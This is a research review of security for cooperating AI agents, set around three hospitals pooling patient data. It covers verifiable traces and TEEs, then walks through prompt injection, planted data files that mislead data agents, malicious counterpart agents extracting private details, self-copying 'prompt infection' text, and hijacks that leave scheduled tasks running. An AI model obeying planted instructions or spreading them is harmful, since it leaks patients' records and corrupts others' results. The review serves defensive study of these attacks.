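Grigor and colleagues' system, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets outsiders check an agent's output without trusting the agent's host. The agent has an identity document listing its model, its tools and the kind of proof each must provide. An execution trace records each step, including what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. To check an output, a verifier tests the proof for every step and makes sure the steps fit together.

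The proofs can come from several sources, and each requires the hospitals to trust something different:

| Method | What it can check | What the hospitals still trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | A model or tool on the host's machine | The chip and its maker |
| TEE proxy | Messages to and from an outside service | The chip, which also sees the messages, and the service |
| Web Proof | Messages to and from an outside service | A notary and the service |
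| Repeated execution | Small programs that always give the same result | A majority of those who rerun the program |
| Cryptographic proof | Small programs and models | Cryptographic assumptions |

Grigor and colleagues prove that a trace that combines several kinds of proof withstands an attacker only if every component does. If one tool relies on a TEE and the model relies on a notary, a host that can break either can forge the part of the trace that relies on it.

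Web Proofs are meant for agents that use a model over the internet, as many do. The host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the model provider, so neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The host can later show the verifier the relevant parts and hide others, such as a password. If the host has changed the model's answer, it no longer matches the commitment.

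Grigor and colleagues used both methods in a trading agent, with a TEE proxy for public market prices and Web Proofs for the model. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model also used a TEE proxy. They accepted the delay because a proxy for the model would have handled the agent's passwords and private instructions in readable form.

Web Proofs protect the result but not the hospitals' notes, which is a serious limitation here. Hospital A, as host, can read everything that passes through the agent. It could also alter B's notes before the agent received them, unless B signed them or supplied them through a service with its own proof. VET does not prevent selective reporting either. If A runs the agent 22 times, it will have 22 valid proofs and can publish whichever it likes. To limit this, the hospitals could agree on the model's random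 choices in advance, if the model then gives the same answer on every run. Old proofs also remain valid, so A could present last year's result as new. Grigor and colleagues suggest addressing this with timestamps or public random numbers.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Agent logs usually come from the agent or its operator, either of which may want to falsify them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls keep the record instead. In the paper's protocol, Sello, each service signs a receipt for what it received and returned, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log whose existing entries nobody can change unnoticed.

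Suppose hospital C owns an agent that runs at hospital A and queries hospital B's database. C gives the agent an access token that contains C's encryption key. When B's database receives a query, it checks the token and uses the key to encrypt a receipt. Because C's token issuer has signed the token, A cannot substitute its own key. The receipt contains the time, the type of action and hashes of the query and the answer, but not their text. If A later reports a different query, C can see that the hashes do not match.

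Unlike VET, receipts can also expose reruns. If the model provider issues them, C will find 22 receipts for an analysis that A claims to have run once. This doesn't work if A runs a model on its own machines, because no outside service is involved to issue receipts.

Figuera acknowledges the other gaps. A dishonest agent that calls no services leaves no receipts, and a service that colludes with the operator can issue false ones. The log might return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Owners could guard against this by downloading the whole log or having services publish each receipt in several independent logs. The log also shows everyone which service signed a receipt, and in medicine even this may be sensitive. A more basic problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and none did when Figuera wrote his draft.

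### A model as the trusted third party

The formal definitions of MPC compare a protocol with an imaginary trusted third party. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a language model could play this role in practice, in what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. For example, a model asked which of two people is richer receives both people's wealth and may answer only "first" or "second".

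The environment must be stateless, so that nothing remains in the model after the answer. It must also control where information can flow, in a way the parties can verify. The model must be trustworthy and capable of doing the task. Shumailov and colleagues say these three properties are only partly achievable today.

The limit on outputs holds even if the model misbehaves, for example because one party has tricked it. An answer chosen from two options can reveal at most 1 bit, and a whole number from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3 bits. But a useful comparison of case notes might need a paragraph of text, which can contain a patient's name. The hospitals would also have to limit how many questions each party may ask, because the bits revealed by successive answers add up.

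Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. Choosing a model is also difficult, because parties can attest it properly only if they know its weights, the numbers that define it. Attackers who know the weights can prepare inputs that mislead the model and test them at leisure.

Duddu and He built a system of this kind, the Trusted Model Environment, which runs a model in a TEE and signs a record of the model, its inputs and its outputs. Two further defences limit what the model's answers reveal. Additional training makes the model less likely to repeat protected details, and a second model checks each answer and has it rewritten if it still reveals any.

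In one test, three models answered questions about a confidential document. Inside a TEE but without two further defences, the models revealed protected details in 59–100% of answers to questions designed to extract them, and in 49–66% when the questions asked them to describe or spell out the details indirectly. With both defences, the rates fell to 1–3% and 2–5% respectively. The TEE stopped the operator from reading the document, but without the other defences, anyone allowed to ask questions could still extract protected details.

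The low rates probably understate the remaining risk. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, was both the monitor and the judge that counted the leaks, so it may have missed the same paraphrases in both roles. The experiment also started with a list of sensitive details, whereas hospitals would have to specify what counts as sensitive. Answers remained about as accurate as before in this task, but in another, which compared several parties' lists, one model's accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

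### Negotiating inside a sealed environment

A TEE can also delete what the parties have disclosed. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay without seeing the idea, but the inventor can't make the investor forget it afterward. The paper proposes that an agent for each side negotiate inside a TEE, which releases the invention and the payment if they reach a deal and deletes everything if they don't.

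In their economic model, an invention worth 100 with investment might earn the inventor only 40 without it. If the investor could take the idea without paying, the inventor would disclose nothing and earn 40. Inside the TEE, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

Because TEEs can fail, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to steal it. Each provider's breach has a probability p of being detected, and providers that are caught each pay a penalty C. The model considers a secret safe if its value is at most

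Φ = kC · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

This formula assumes that detecting one breach exposes all the colluding providers. (An intermediate step in the paper uses a different probability of detection, which does not lead to this formula.) With a penalty of $10 million and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, and three can protect one worth $210 million. But if providers can attack their own machines in private, detection may be much less likely. With a 5% chance of detection, three providers can protect a secret worth only about $5 million.

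The arrangement also requires agents that disclose more when it is safe. In an early trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate in such a protected environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than those that could not. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, suspected that the models could not tell whether they were protected, and tested how they respond to evidence about their protection.

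Bottazzi and Park had ten models each play an inventor's agent replying to an investor. They used ten inventions and four versions of the evidence, and ran each combination of model, invention and evidence five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
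|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A failed check reduced disclosure by between 40% and 99% in all ten models, compared with the claim alone. A successful check increased disclosure in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.237 to 0.640), but reduced it in three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 0.569 to 0.163). Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can recognise danger but cannot reliably verify that they are safe.

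That conclusion assumes that a model discloses more when it considers itself safer, but a model may have other reasons to hold back. There was also no real TEE, and the "attestation" was a tool that returned true or false.

The first two rows of the table are the most useful to a malicious venue. An unsupported statement that the agent was in a TEE raised disclosure by 47%. A venue that controls the agent's context can insert that statement, and it can make a fake attestation tool return "true". It would have no reason to show the agent a failed check, the one signal that all ten models heeded. Hospital B should therefore not let its agent decide whether to send the notes. Ordinary code on B's own machines should check the attestation first, as the owners do in AgenTEE, and send nothing if the check fails.

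## What changes when an agent is compromised?

Hospital B can have ordinary code check an attestation of hospital A's machine before B's agent sends anything, but this check doesn't show that the agent still does what B wants.

An agent decides what to do next partly from what it has read, including text written by other parties, so a party can change the agent's behaviour by sending it a message, without breaking into anything. Messages can't do this in the cryptographic protocols described earlier. When hospital B receives the share 548 from A, a fixed program adds it to the other shares, and no value of the share would make the program send out patient records. The security proofs assume that the program has no bugs that would allow this.

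Prompt injection can make an honest hospital's agent break the protocol. If a comment in C's table makes B's agent send out patient names, B has deviated from the protocol from A's point of view, even though everyone at B follows the rules. The honest-but-curious assumption must therefore hold for B's agent as well as for B, but B's management can vouch only for the hospital's intentions.

### A poor fit with adaptive corruption

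Of the classical models, adaptive corruption comes closest to describing a compromised agent, since it lets the attacker choose victims during the run. But it treats corruption as an event outside the protocol, such as a break-in at B's server, whereas an attacker can corrupt an agent through the protocol's own messages. It also limits how many parties the attacker can corrupt.

The limit is also harder to justify for agents. If an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into each of three independently run servers, the chance of breaking into all three is 0.1%. But if three agents use the same model and read the same doctored file, and it misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others too. If each agent has a 10% chance of being misled, the chance that all three are misled may therefore be close to 10%.

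The classical attacker is stronger in another respect. An attacker who corrupts B in the adaptive model learns everything B holds and dictates all its later messages, while one who plants a sentence gets only what the agent can be induced to do with the data and tools it has. It is therefore safe to treat a compromised agent as a fully corrupted party, and an adaptive security proof still applies if the number of such agents stays within the proof's limit. However, the proof protects only honest parties' data, so it no longer covers B's records once B's agent is compromised.

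### Routes to a compromised agent

| Route | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text in records or messages | A comment in C's table asks for patient names | Permission to contribute data or send messages |
| Tampered tool | The program A's agent uses to open spreadsheets also copies them elsewhere | Access to the tool or its supplier |
| Poisoned memory | A false note saved last month makes A's agent subtract ten cases from C's count | One chance to get the note stored |
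| Altered model | B's model behaves normally until it reads a certain phrase | Access to the training data or model files |
| Stolen credentials | An intruder sends queries in the name of B's agent | The agent's password or access token |

The first route is open to every participant in the analysis, and most of the experiments below focus on it. The routes also differ in how a hospital recovers. Restarting an agent clears the text it has just read, but a false note in its memory, a tampered tool or an altered model remains. If credentials are stolen, the agent itself may be working perfectly, and the hospital has to cancel them.

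### The confused deputy

A compromised agent often breaks no access rule, because it already has permission to do what the attacker wants. Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

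In the traditional remedy, the user hands over a permission along with the file name, and the compiler writes the debugging output with the user's rights and the statistics with its own. This relies on the compiler always keeping the two sets of rights apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because it has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data. If A's agent holds both its own rights and those of C's agent, a well-chosen message from C may cause it to use the wrong ones.

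Limiting what an agent can read when it answers another party still works after the agent is compromised, as long as the agent cannot choose whether the limit applies. Suppose C's agent asks A's agent which patients it counted. A's agent can normally read their names, because A's researcher needs them. But if ordinary code at A runs every question from C through an account that can see only totals, the agent cannot reveal the names in its reply unless they are already in its context from earlier work.

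### Why MPC and TEEs carry out the request anyway

Suppose text in B's file causes A's agent to enter 20 cases in the joint count instead of 120. Even malicious-secure MPC accepts false inputs, so the protocol will return a total of 145 instead of 245. MPC also hides A's count from B, but A's agent knows the count and can reveal it to B in its next message.

A TEE doesn't help either, because the agent can open a doctored note after B has checked the attestation. The program and its hash stay the same, and the encrypted connection carries whatever the agent sends.

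Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, express the missing condition in a formula. Let x be something an agent receives, such as a message or result, and let a be an action based on it. Then

Auth(x, a) = Valid(x) ∧ Allowed(x, a).

Valid means x meets the protocol's rules on identity and format, and Allowed means x has the authority to justify a in this task. A signed reply from a payment service proves that the service sent it, but not that the service may approve payments. Signatures, attestation and MPC proofs are all evidence of validity, but someone still has to specify what is allowed and enforce it wherever an agent acts on what it receives.

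### Attacks on agents that analyse databases

*Data Agents Under Attack* considers two adversaries. One is an outside contributor who supplies data, as hospital B does. The other is an inside user, such as A's researcher, who questions the agent over several turns. They may collude but usually don't need to, because a contributor can plant something that an innocent user later triggers with an ordinary question.

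In one example, a user asks for total revenue. The database's own description of the revenue column says to use the amounts as stored, but a planted file says to multiply them by 1.5. No rule determines which source takes precedence. The agent follows the file, so revenue of $100 million becomes $150 million. The paper identifies eight weaknesses of this kind:

| Stage | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
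| Interpreting the data | No rule for conflicting sources | The planted revenue file |
| | No check on where data come from | A note in a table cell asks for the full customer contact list, and the agent includes it |
| Running the analysis | No limit on a query's cost | Comparing similar customers in a table of 30 million rows exhausts the memory |
| | Programs that calculate differently | For 37/1000, SQL gives 0 and Python gives 0.037, and the agent keeps trying to reconcile them |
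| | No limit on the number of steps | A request to keep refining until nothing is missed never ends |
| Enforcing the policy | Rules forgotten in long sessions | The agent releases tax records it refused to release at the start |
| | Excessive permissions | Through a shared account, the agent opens tables that are closed to the user |
| | No account of combined answers | Two totals differ by a single taxpayer |

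The researchers derived 14 attack techniques from these weaknesses to hijack the agent into forbidden actions, mislead it into wrong answers, or drain time and computing power. They prepared 25 attacks for each technique, 350 in all, and ran them on four open-source agents and two commercial services. Only 275 of the attacks could be used on BigQuery, because it runs only SQL. The researchers also repeated the full set on one agent with three other models, bringing the total to 3,075 tests.

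Four metrics describe the results. Blast radius measures how far a hijacking spreads, from 0 for no effect to 4 for an effect on the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. Relative error is |v̂ − v*| / v*, where v̂ is the agent's answer and v* is the answer the attacker wanted. Resource amplification compares the resources used by a request with those used by a similar harmless one. The attack success rate counts as a success any unauthorised effect, any answer within 10% of the attacker's target, and any request that uses about five times the normal resources or more. In the revenue example, an answer between $135 million and $165 million would count.

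Averaging the paper's success rates for each goal gives the following picture:

| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks (commercial) | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery (commercial) | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter's low attack success rates don't show that it is secure, because it often failed to connect to the database at all. Databricks resisted almost every hijacking attempt, frequently citing the policy it had to follow, but more than half the attempts to mislead it succeeded. Both results are possible because an agent can use a false definition from a file without doing anything forbidden. The hospitals have more reason to worry about misleading data than about hijacking, since a doctored file could give them a wrong total even if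 their agents obeyed every rule.

Some hijackings outlasted the answer that triggered them. In 8–19% of attempts on the open-source agents, the effect persisted for the rest of the session but went no further. In three of these agents, 3–9% of attempts reached beyond the workspace, and some created scheduled tasks that kept running. No attempt reached beyond the workspace in DB-GPT, which runs code inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine.

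Replacing DB-GPT's original model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash reduced the share of all attacks that succeeded from 36% to 17–18%. The paper concludes that replacing the model redistributes the risk without removing it, which is true of individual techniques but understates the overall improvement. Each technique had only 25 attacks per system, so one attack changes its success rate by 4 percentage points, and small differences between systems mean little.

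### When the other agent is the adversary

In those tests, the attacker planted data or typed prompts. An attacker who controls another party's agent can also adapt to each reply. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies an assistant that arranges travel, insurance or a house purchase with a service provider's agent. The assistant can read its user's emails, calendar and financial records, and use tools to send emails or cancel appointments. The provider's agent is malicious or compromised, but it can only send messages to the assistant.

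Gomaa and colleagues wrote 864 attacks against 12 invented users. In the 611 privacy attacks, the provider's agent asks for information the provider doesn't need and gives a plausible reason. For example, an estate agent may need to know that a couple wants a room for visiting family, but not who visits, how often, or where they live. In the 253 security attacks, the provider's agent tries to sell the user unwanted extras or get the user's assistant to misuse its tools, for instance by cancelling medical appointments to reduce the stress of moving. The provider's agent also pursues the real task, and usually makes its harmful request in the second or third turn, after the two agents have begun to cooperate.

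Across seven models, the paper reports that privacy attacks succeeded in 37–88% of cases and security attacks in 2–60%. These ranges mix results for travel alone with averages over all three settings. The travel results allow a direct comparison, because all seven models took part:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Task completed (in the privacy tests) |
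|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |

The larger model in each family leaked more than the smaller one, and Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. But capability doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed about as much of the task as GPT-5 and leaked considerably less. Claude Sonnet 4 also disclosed private details in more than half the privacy tests while almost never taking a harmful action, so testing a model for one weakness is little help in predicting the other.

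The data most often exposed were those the provider needed only in a less specific form. In the insurance and house-purchase settings, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed the exact details in 91–94% of such cases, compared with 58–72% for data unrelated to the task. A hospital's agent faces the same difficulty when it has to describe a case without identifying the patient. An attack may also be hard to recognize, because a question like "Can you tell me more about this patient?" looks routine.

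GPT-5 looked for facts and actions listed in advance to judge whether the attacks had succeeded. A human check found no errors in 80 privacy verdicts and 2 errors in 40 security verdicts. However, the users were fictional, another model simulated their tools, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that a polite conversation could extract so much.

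### Whether a successful attack does any harm

Later agents in a chain may catch an attack that fooled the first one. Liu and colleagues tested this with an adversary that operates one properly registered agent and can alter only what that agent may normally publish or send. The adversary cannot steal credentials, tamper with another agent's tools or break into a host.

In one scenario, a coordinator must check whether a batch of payments has been approved. The adversary gives a misleading description of its own service, so the coordinator asks it instead of the proper one. A second agent, which handles the payments, may then accept the false approval or check it against the records. The coordinator makes the same mistake either way, but the payment agent prepares the batch for submission only if it accepts the false approval.

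Liu and colleagues built 975 pairs of tasks, one malicious and one harmless in each pair. They ran them with three models over three protocols that let agents find and message one another: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The first step of an attack often succeeded in at least 90% of tasks. Between 7.1% and 100% of those successes affected the outcome, depending on the protocol, model and type of attack.

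On ANP, false claims in messages got through in 89–97% of tasks, but only 7–19% of those that got through affected the outcome, perhaps because later agents asked for evidence. Attacks that sent a task to the wrong recipient got through less often on ANP and BCS, in 48–67% of tasks, but 93–100% of those affected the outcome. A test that measured only whether attacks got through would wrongly rank false claims as the greater danger.

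It was also hard to tell afterwards which agent was responsible. A model asked to name the culprit from the protocols' own logs alone had an average F1 score of 29.7%, a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The score rose to 95.5% when the model also had records of who had been selected, what each agent had received and used, and what changed as a result. Hospitals that rely on the fear of exposure to deter cheating would need such records. Even then, they might be able to identify only the agent that misbehaved and not the person who compromised it.

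The same model acted as the agents and judged many of the outcomes, so its judgments may have repeated the agents' mistakes. The study also leaves out collusion and most of the routes to compromise in the table above.

### Narrow permissions

Since text may always mislead an agent, the NCSC advises limiting the damage. According to SecurityBrief UK, it recommends controlling which internal systems an AI component can access and which actions it can trigger. An NCSC expert says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a suitable use for a language model. Willison (2026), a software developer, similarly endorses running coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

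At hospital A, this could mean that the agent reads only the table of drug reactions and connects only to B and C. A separate program could hold the password and add it to approved requests. An attacker who misleads the agent then can't get A's other records or send anything to an unknown address. These limits also make the agent less flexible, because if it notices something odd, it can't look in another table without asking a person for access.

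Narrow permissions do little to protect against false information, because an agent that is only allowed to report a count can still report the wrong count. DB-GPT's sandbox kept every attack away from the host machine, but 31% of the attempts to mislead the agent still succeeded.

### Fixed tools instead of free code

Many data agents write their own programs, so a compromised agent can write one that copies or deletes records. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the agent to a fixed set of tools. Its 100 tools each perform a simple operation, such as filtering rows or calculating a mean, and can't change the original data. A tool that produces a table saves it locally and gives the agent only the file name.

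To measure the cost, K and colleagues tested 15 open models on 2,063 questions. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored as follows:

| Questions | With its own code | With fixed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 89.2% |
| Hard | 94.0% | 69.6% |

Hard questions took about 16 tool calls on average. The comparison somewhat favours code, because K and colleagues kept only questions for which several models had written programs that gave matching answers. They also showed the model five sample rows when it wrote code but not when it used the tools. When they gave it those rows and a correct program as a guide, its score with tools on hard questions rose from 69.6% to 74.9%. For a simple count like the hospitals', using fixed tools would reduce accuracy very little.

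InData did not test any attacks, and its tools leave gaps. An agent could filter a table down to one patient and then ask for the mean age, which is that patient's age. K and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries can reveal sensitive information through aggregates, but here two calls are enough. A tool for hospital data would have to refuse small groups and keep track of the privacy budget. The agent also types its final answer into a reporting tool, so a compromised agent can calculate 120 and report 20. The hospital could prevent this by having ordinary code pass on the calculated figure directly.

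K and colleagues had a language model write the tools, and acknowledge that this could have introduced errors. A hospital should have people write or review its tools, which is feasible for 100 small functions but not for every program an agent might write.

### Policies that the agent cannot override

*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricts what agents can send as well as what they can do. Agents can only message one another using a predefined form with named fields, such as a task number, a patient's name and a phone number. Before a message is delivered or a tool runs, ordinary software checks the action against a written policy and can block it, hide certain fields or record a warning.

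A policy can depend on the recipient and on what happened earlier. In the paper's hospital example, one agent searches for patients and another writes to them. A rule that the second agent may use only recent data looks roughly like this:

send_outreach → ONCE[0, 3600] get_patients.

One rule allows a message to patients only if an agent has searched the database within the past hour. Another hides names and phone numbers from the agents that plan the campaign but lets the agent that contacts patients see them.

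Cui and colleagues tested the hospital system and a travel-booking system with a compromised agent that either collected the data it received or asked for more. Without Maris, private data reached that agent in 75–80% of the hospital tests and in all the travel tests. Maris blocked all of these leaks, and the agents still completed every task. It slowed the systems by 1.1–9.3%, adding 1.13 seconds on average. The tests covered only 20 tasks per system and used a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

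The zero is not very surprising, because software that removes the phone-number field will always remove it. It is harder to tell whether the policy covers everything that matters. If another field accepts ordinary text, an agent could put the phone number there, and the software would detect only that the field contains text. The compromised agent in these tests was seeking the data, and one that already held the data would have more reason to try this. Limiting fields to numbers or fixed lists would largely prevent it. Maris also does not check whether a permitted value is true.

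Writing the policies also takes work. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o translate two requirements into formal rules, ten times each. All 20 rules caught the violations the researchers tested, but one also blocked legitimate work because of missing quotation marks.

Liu and colleagues tested a less rigid guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. It applies fixed rules first and asks a language model about unclear cases. On 195 finance tasks, it reduced the share of attacks whose first step succeeded from 86.1% to 53.8%. Among those attacks, the share that affected the outcome fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Combining the two rates for each type of attack suggests that the proportion of tasks harmed fell from roughly 58% to 16%. Task completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1% on average, and to 76.7% in the worst case. The guard can handle requests that nobody foresaw,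 but an attacker may also mislead the language model it uses.

Maris avoids that weakness by leaving the decision to ordinary code, but it assumes nobody has taken over the machine it runs on. If hospital A hosts all the agents, its administrators could switch the checks off, so B and C would have to run their own.

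## How does contamination pass between agents?

Cross-agent contamination occurs when instructions, false findings or private data pass from one agent into another's context, memory or output, where they do not belong. For example, if text in hospital C's table misleads hospital A's agent, the agents at B and C may be misled too, because they read what A's agent writes. An agent that miscounts or pastes a patient's record into a message also contaminates the others, even without an attacker.

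### What spreads, and by which route

Agents can send one another messages, use a shared memory, and reuse summaries that another agent wrote. They may also share a context, which means that one model receives several agents' inputs in a single prompt. Each route can carry all three kinds of contamination:

| Route | Instruction | False finding | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A's agent repeats a planted request for patient names in its question to B's agent | A's agent tells B's agent that C has 800 cases instead of 80 | A's agent attaches a patient's full record to a question about dosage |
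| Shared context | One model plans for all three agents, and a line in C's notes changes what it has B's agent do | The model uses C's wrong count when it writes B's report | B's notes are still in the prompt when the model answers A |
| Shared memory | An agent saves the planted request as a standing rule | An agent saves the figure 800, and next month's analysis starts from it | An agent saves a patient's history, and another hospital's agent retrieves it |
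| Reused summary | A summary lists the planted request under "next steps" | A summary gives the total as 965 and omits where it came from | A summary describes a patient so closely that a reader can recognise her |

An instruction makes the agent at the receiving hospital, B, act against the hospital, so B may lose its own records. A false finding leaves B's records safe but makes its conclusions wrong, and B may publish them under its own name. Private data may not affect B's analysis, but B now holds a record it has no right to, which it must protect and probably delete. The patient's privacy has suffered even if nobody at B reads the record.

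An instruction does harm only if the receiving agent obeys it, and a false finding does harm only if the agent believes it. Private data can remain in an agent's logs even if the agent ignores the data. Training an agent to refuse suspicious orders therefore helps with only part of the problem, since a false finding such as a wrong count looks like ordinary work.

According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), false findings spread when agents treat one another's outputs as premises, when repetition makes a claim look better supported, and when agents store unverified claims and reuse them. Suppose C's agent reports 800 cases to A and B, and A's agent repeats the figure to B. B's agent has then received the figure from two agents, but both reports originate with C. It can detect the shared origin only if the messages state where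 the figure came from.

Shared memory can leak private data without any mistake or attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and saves useful methods in a common "playbook". When one user runs crystallography experiments, the agent records her preferred settings. Another user later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary reveals the first user's unpublished research. The agent saves whatever improves its work and cannot tell which notes are sensitive.

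### A simple model of spread

If an affected agent reaches k others and affects each with probability p, it affects kp others on average. Each of those affects another kp on average, so the expected number of newly affected agents at step n is (kp)ⁿ, which grows with each step when kp exceeds 1.

If each affected agent can reach k = 4 others and misleads each with probability p = 0.3, then kp is 1.2, and the tenth step adds about 6 agents on average. If k is 2 and p is still 0.3, then kp is 0.6, and the total number ever affected, including the first agent, averages 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Halving the number of agents each one can reach therefore stops the growth without making any agent harder to mislead.

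Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, the contamination eventually dies out in about 60% of cases, including the 24% in which the first agent affects nobody. The average grows because the contamination keeps spreading in the other 40%.

The model also assumes that there are always new agents to reach, which is false for three hospitals. A's agent can reach only two others, so kp is 0.6 and the model predicts that the contamination will fade. But the chance that it spreads beyond A's agent is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If B's and C's agents can also contaminate each other with probability 0.3, the chance that both are contaminated is 22%. For a small group, these probabilities are more useful than the average growth.

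A value of p measured with single messages is of little use for predicting the risk in a long exchange. If each message had an independent 30% chance of affecting B's agent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of ten messages would succeed. But the chances are probably not independent, because an agent that recognises a trick once may recognise it every time.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) replaces k with a map of which agents read which others' outputs. It follows one falsehood across the map and estimates the probability that each agent has adopted it. The propagation probability β is the chance that one agent's output leads another to use the falsehood as a premise. The map suits small groups better than k does because it distinguishes a coordinator whose messages everyone reads from an agent whose messages nobody reads.

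### One prompt for several robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested how contamination passes through shared context in a simulated kitchen. Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. A central program put both robots' observations into one prompt, which GPT-4o-mini used to choose an action for each robot. The researchers added a notice to one robot's observations, claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and should be broken. They ran each condition five times and repeated the test with a third robot, Charlie.

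| Who received the notice | Runs in which another robot acted on it |
|---|---|
| Alice, first of two in the prompt | Bob: 100% |
| Bob, second of two | Alice: 0% |
| Alice, first of three | Bob: 60%, Charlie: 60% |
| Charlie, last of three | Alice: 0%, Bob: 0% |

Five runs is very few, so the percentages are rough. Five successes out of five are compatible with any true rate above about 48%, and when Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the first condition, Bob acted on the notice in only 60% of runs. The difference between the two directions still seems real.

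Nagaraja and colleagues attribute it to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model had already chosen Alice's action when it reached the notice given to Bob. But in their set-up the model receives all the observations before it writes any action, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model may instead have tended to give the extra job to a robot later in the list. When both robots had the notice, Bob averaged 7.2 destructive actions and Alice 2.4. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend putting agents that handle untrusted text last in a shared prompt, but if delegation was the cause, another model might delegate differently.

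The experiment also shows how contamination can mislead an investigator. When only Alice had the notice, she averaged 0.6 destructive actions and Bob averaged 2.0, so anyone who looked only at the robots' behaviour would have blamed Bob. In three of the five runs, the robots finished the job with the fridge, so a check of the assigned task would have found nothing wrong.

Giving each robot a separate prompt reduced Bob's rate from 60% to 0%, though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried 11 other wordings once each, and none made Bob do any damage. In the twelfth, they claimed that the egg was spreading salmonella to the bread and lettuce, the food Bob was supposed to put away. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four. Bob broke the egg in one run, after he had finished his own task.

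In the other three runs where Bob's reasoning mentioned the claim, he did the right work for a false reason. He had ignored instructions that conflicted with his task, but he accepted a false finding that seemed to support it. If each hospital runs its own model, there is no shared prompt, but a shared memory can still pass such a claim between them. The study used only one small model in one simulated room, so it shows that these routes exist but not how common such failures are.

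### Instructions that copy themselves

The robots' notice reached Bob because a central program passed it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) had earlier shown that planted text can also make agents copy it to one another. The text tells an agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole text in its output. It also has a space where agents add data. In the paper's example, a web page infects an agent that reads documents, a database agent adds internal records to the text, and a coding agent sends the records to the attacker.

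Lee and Tiwari tested 360 pairs of user requests and attacks on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every agent could read the full message history, the attack text could reach later agents even when one agent failed to copy it. If agents saw only part of the history, one such failure stopped the spread, and success rates were about 20% lower. Under that restriction, attacks that didn't copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent.

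GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, but apparently not because it was more careful. GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 66% of the failed attacks against it, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often did nothing or made an error. Lee and Tiwari conclude that stronger models aren't necessarily safer, because once compromised they carry out the attacker's instructions more accurately.

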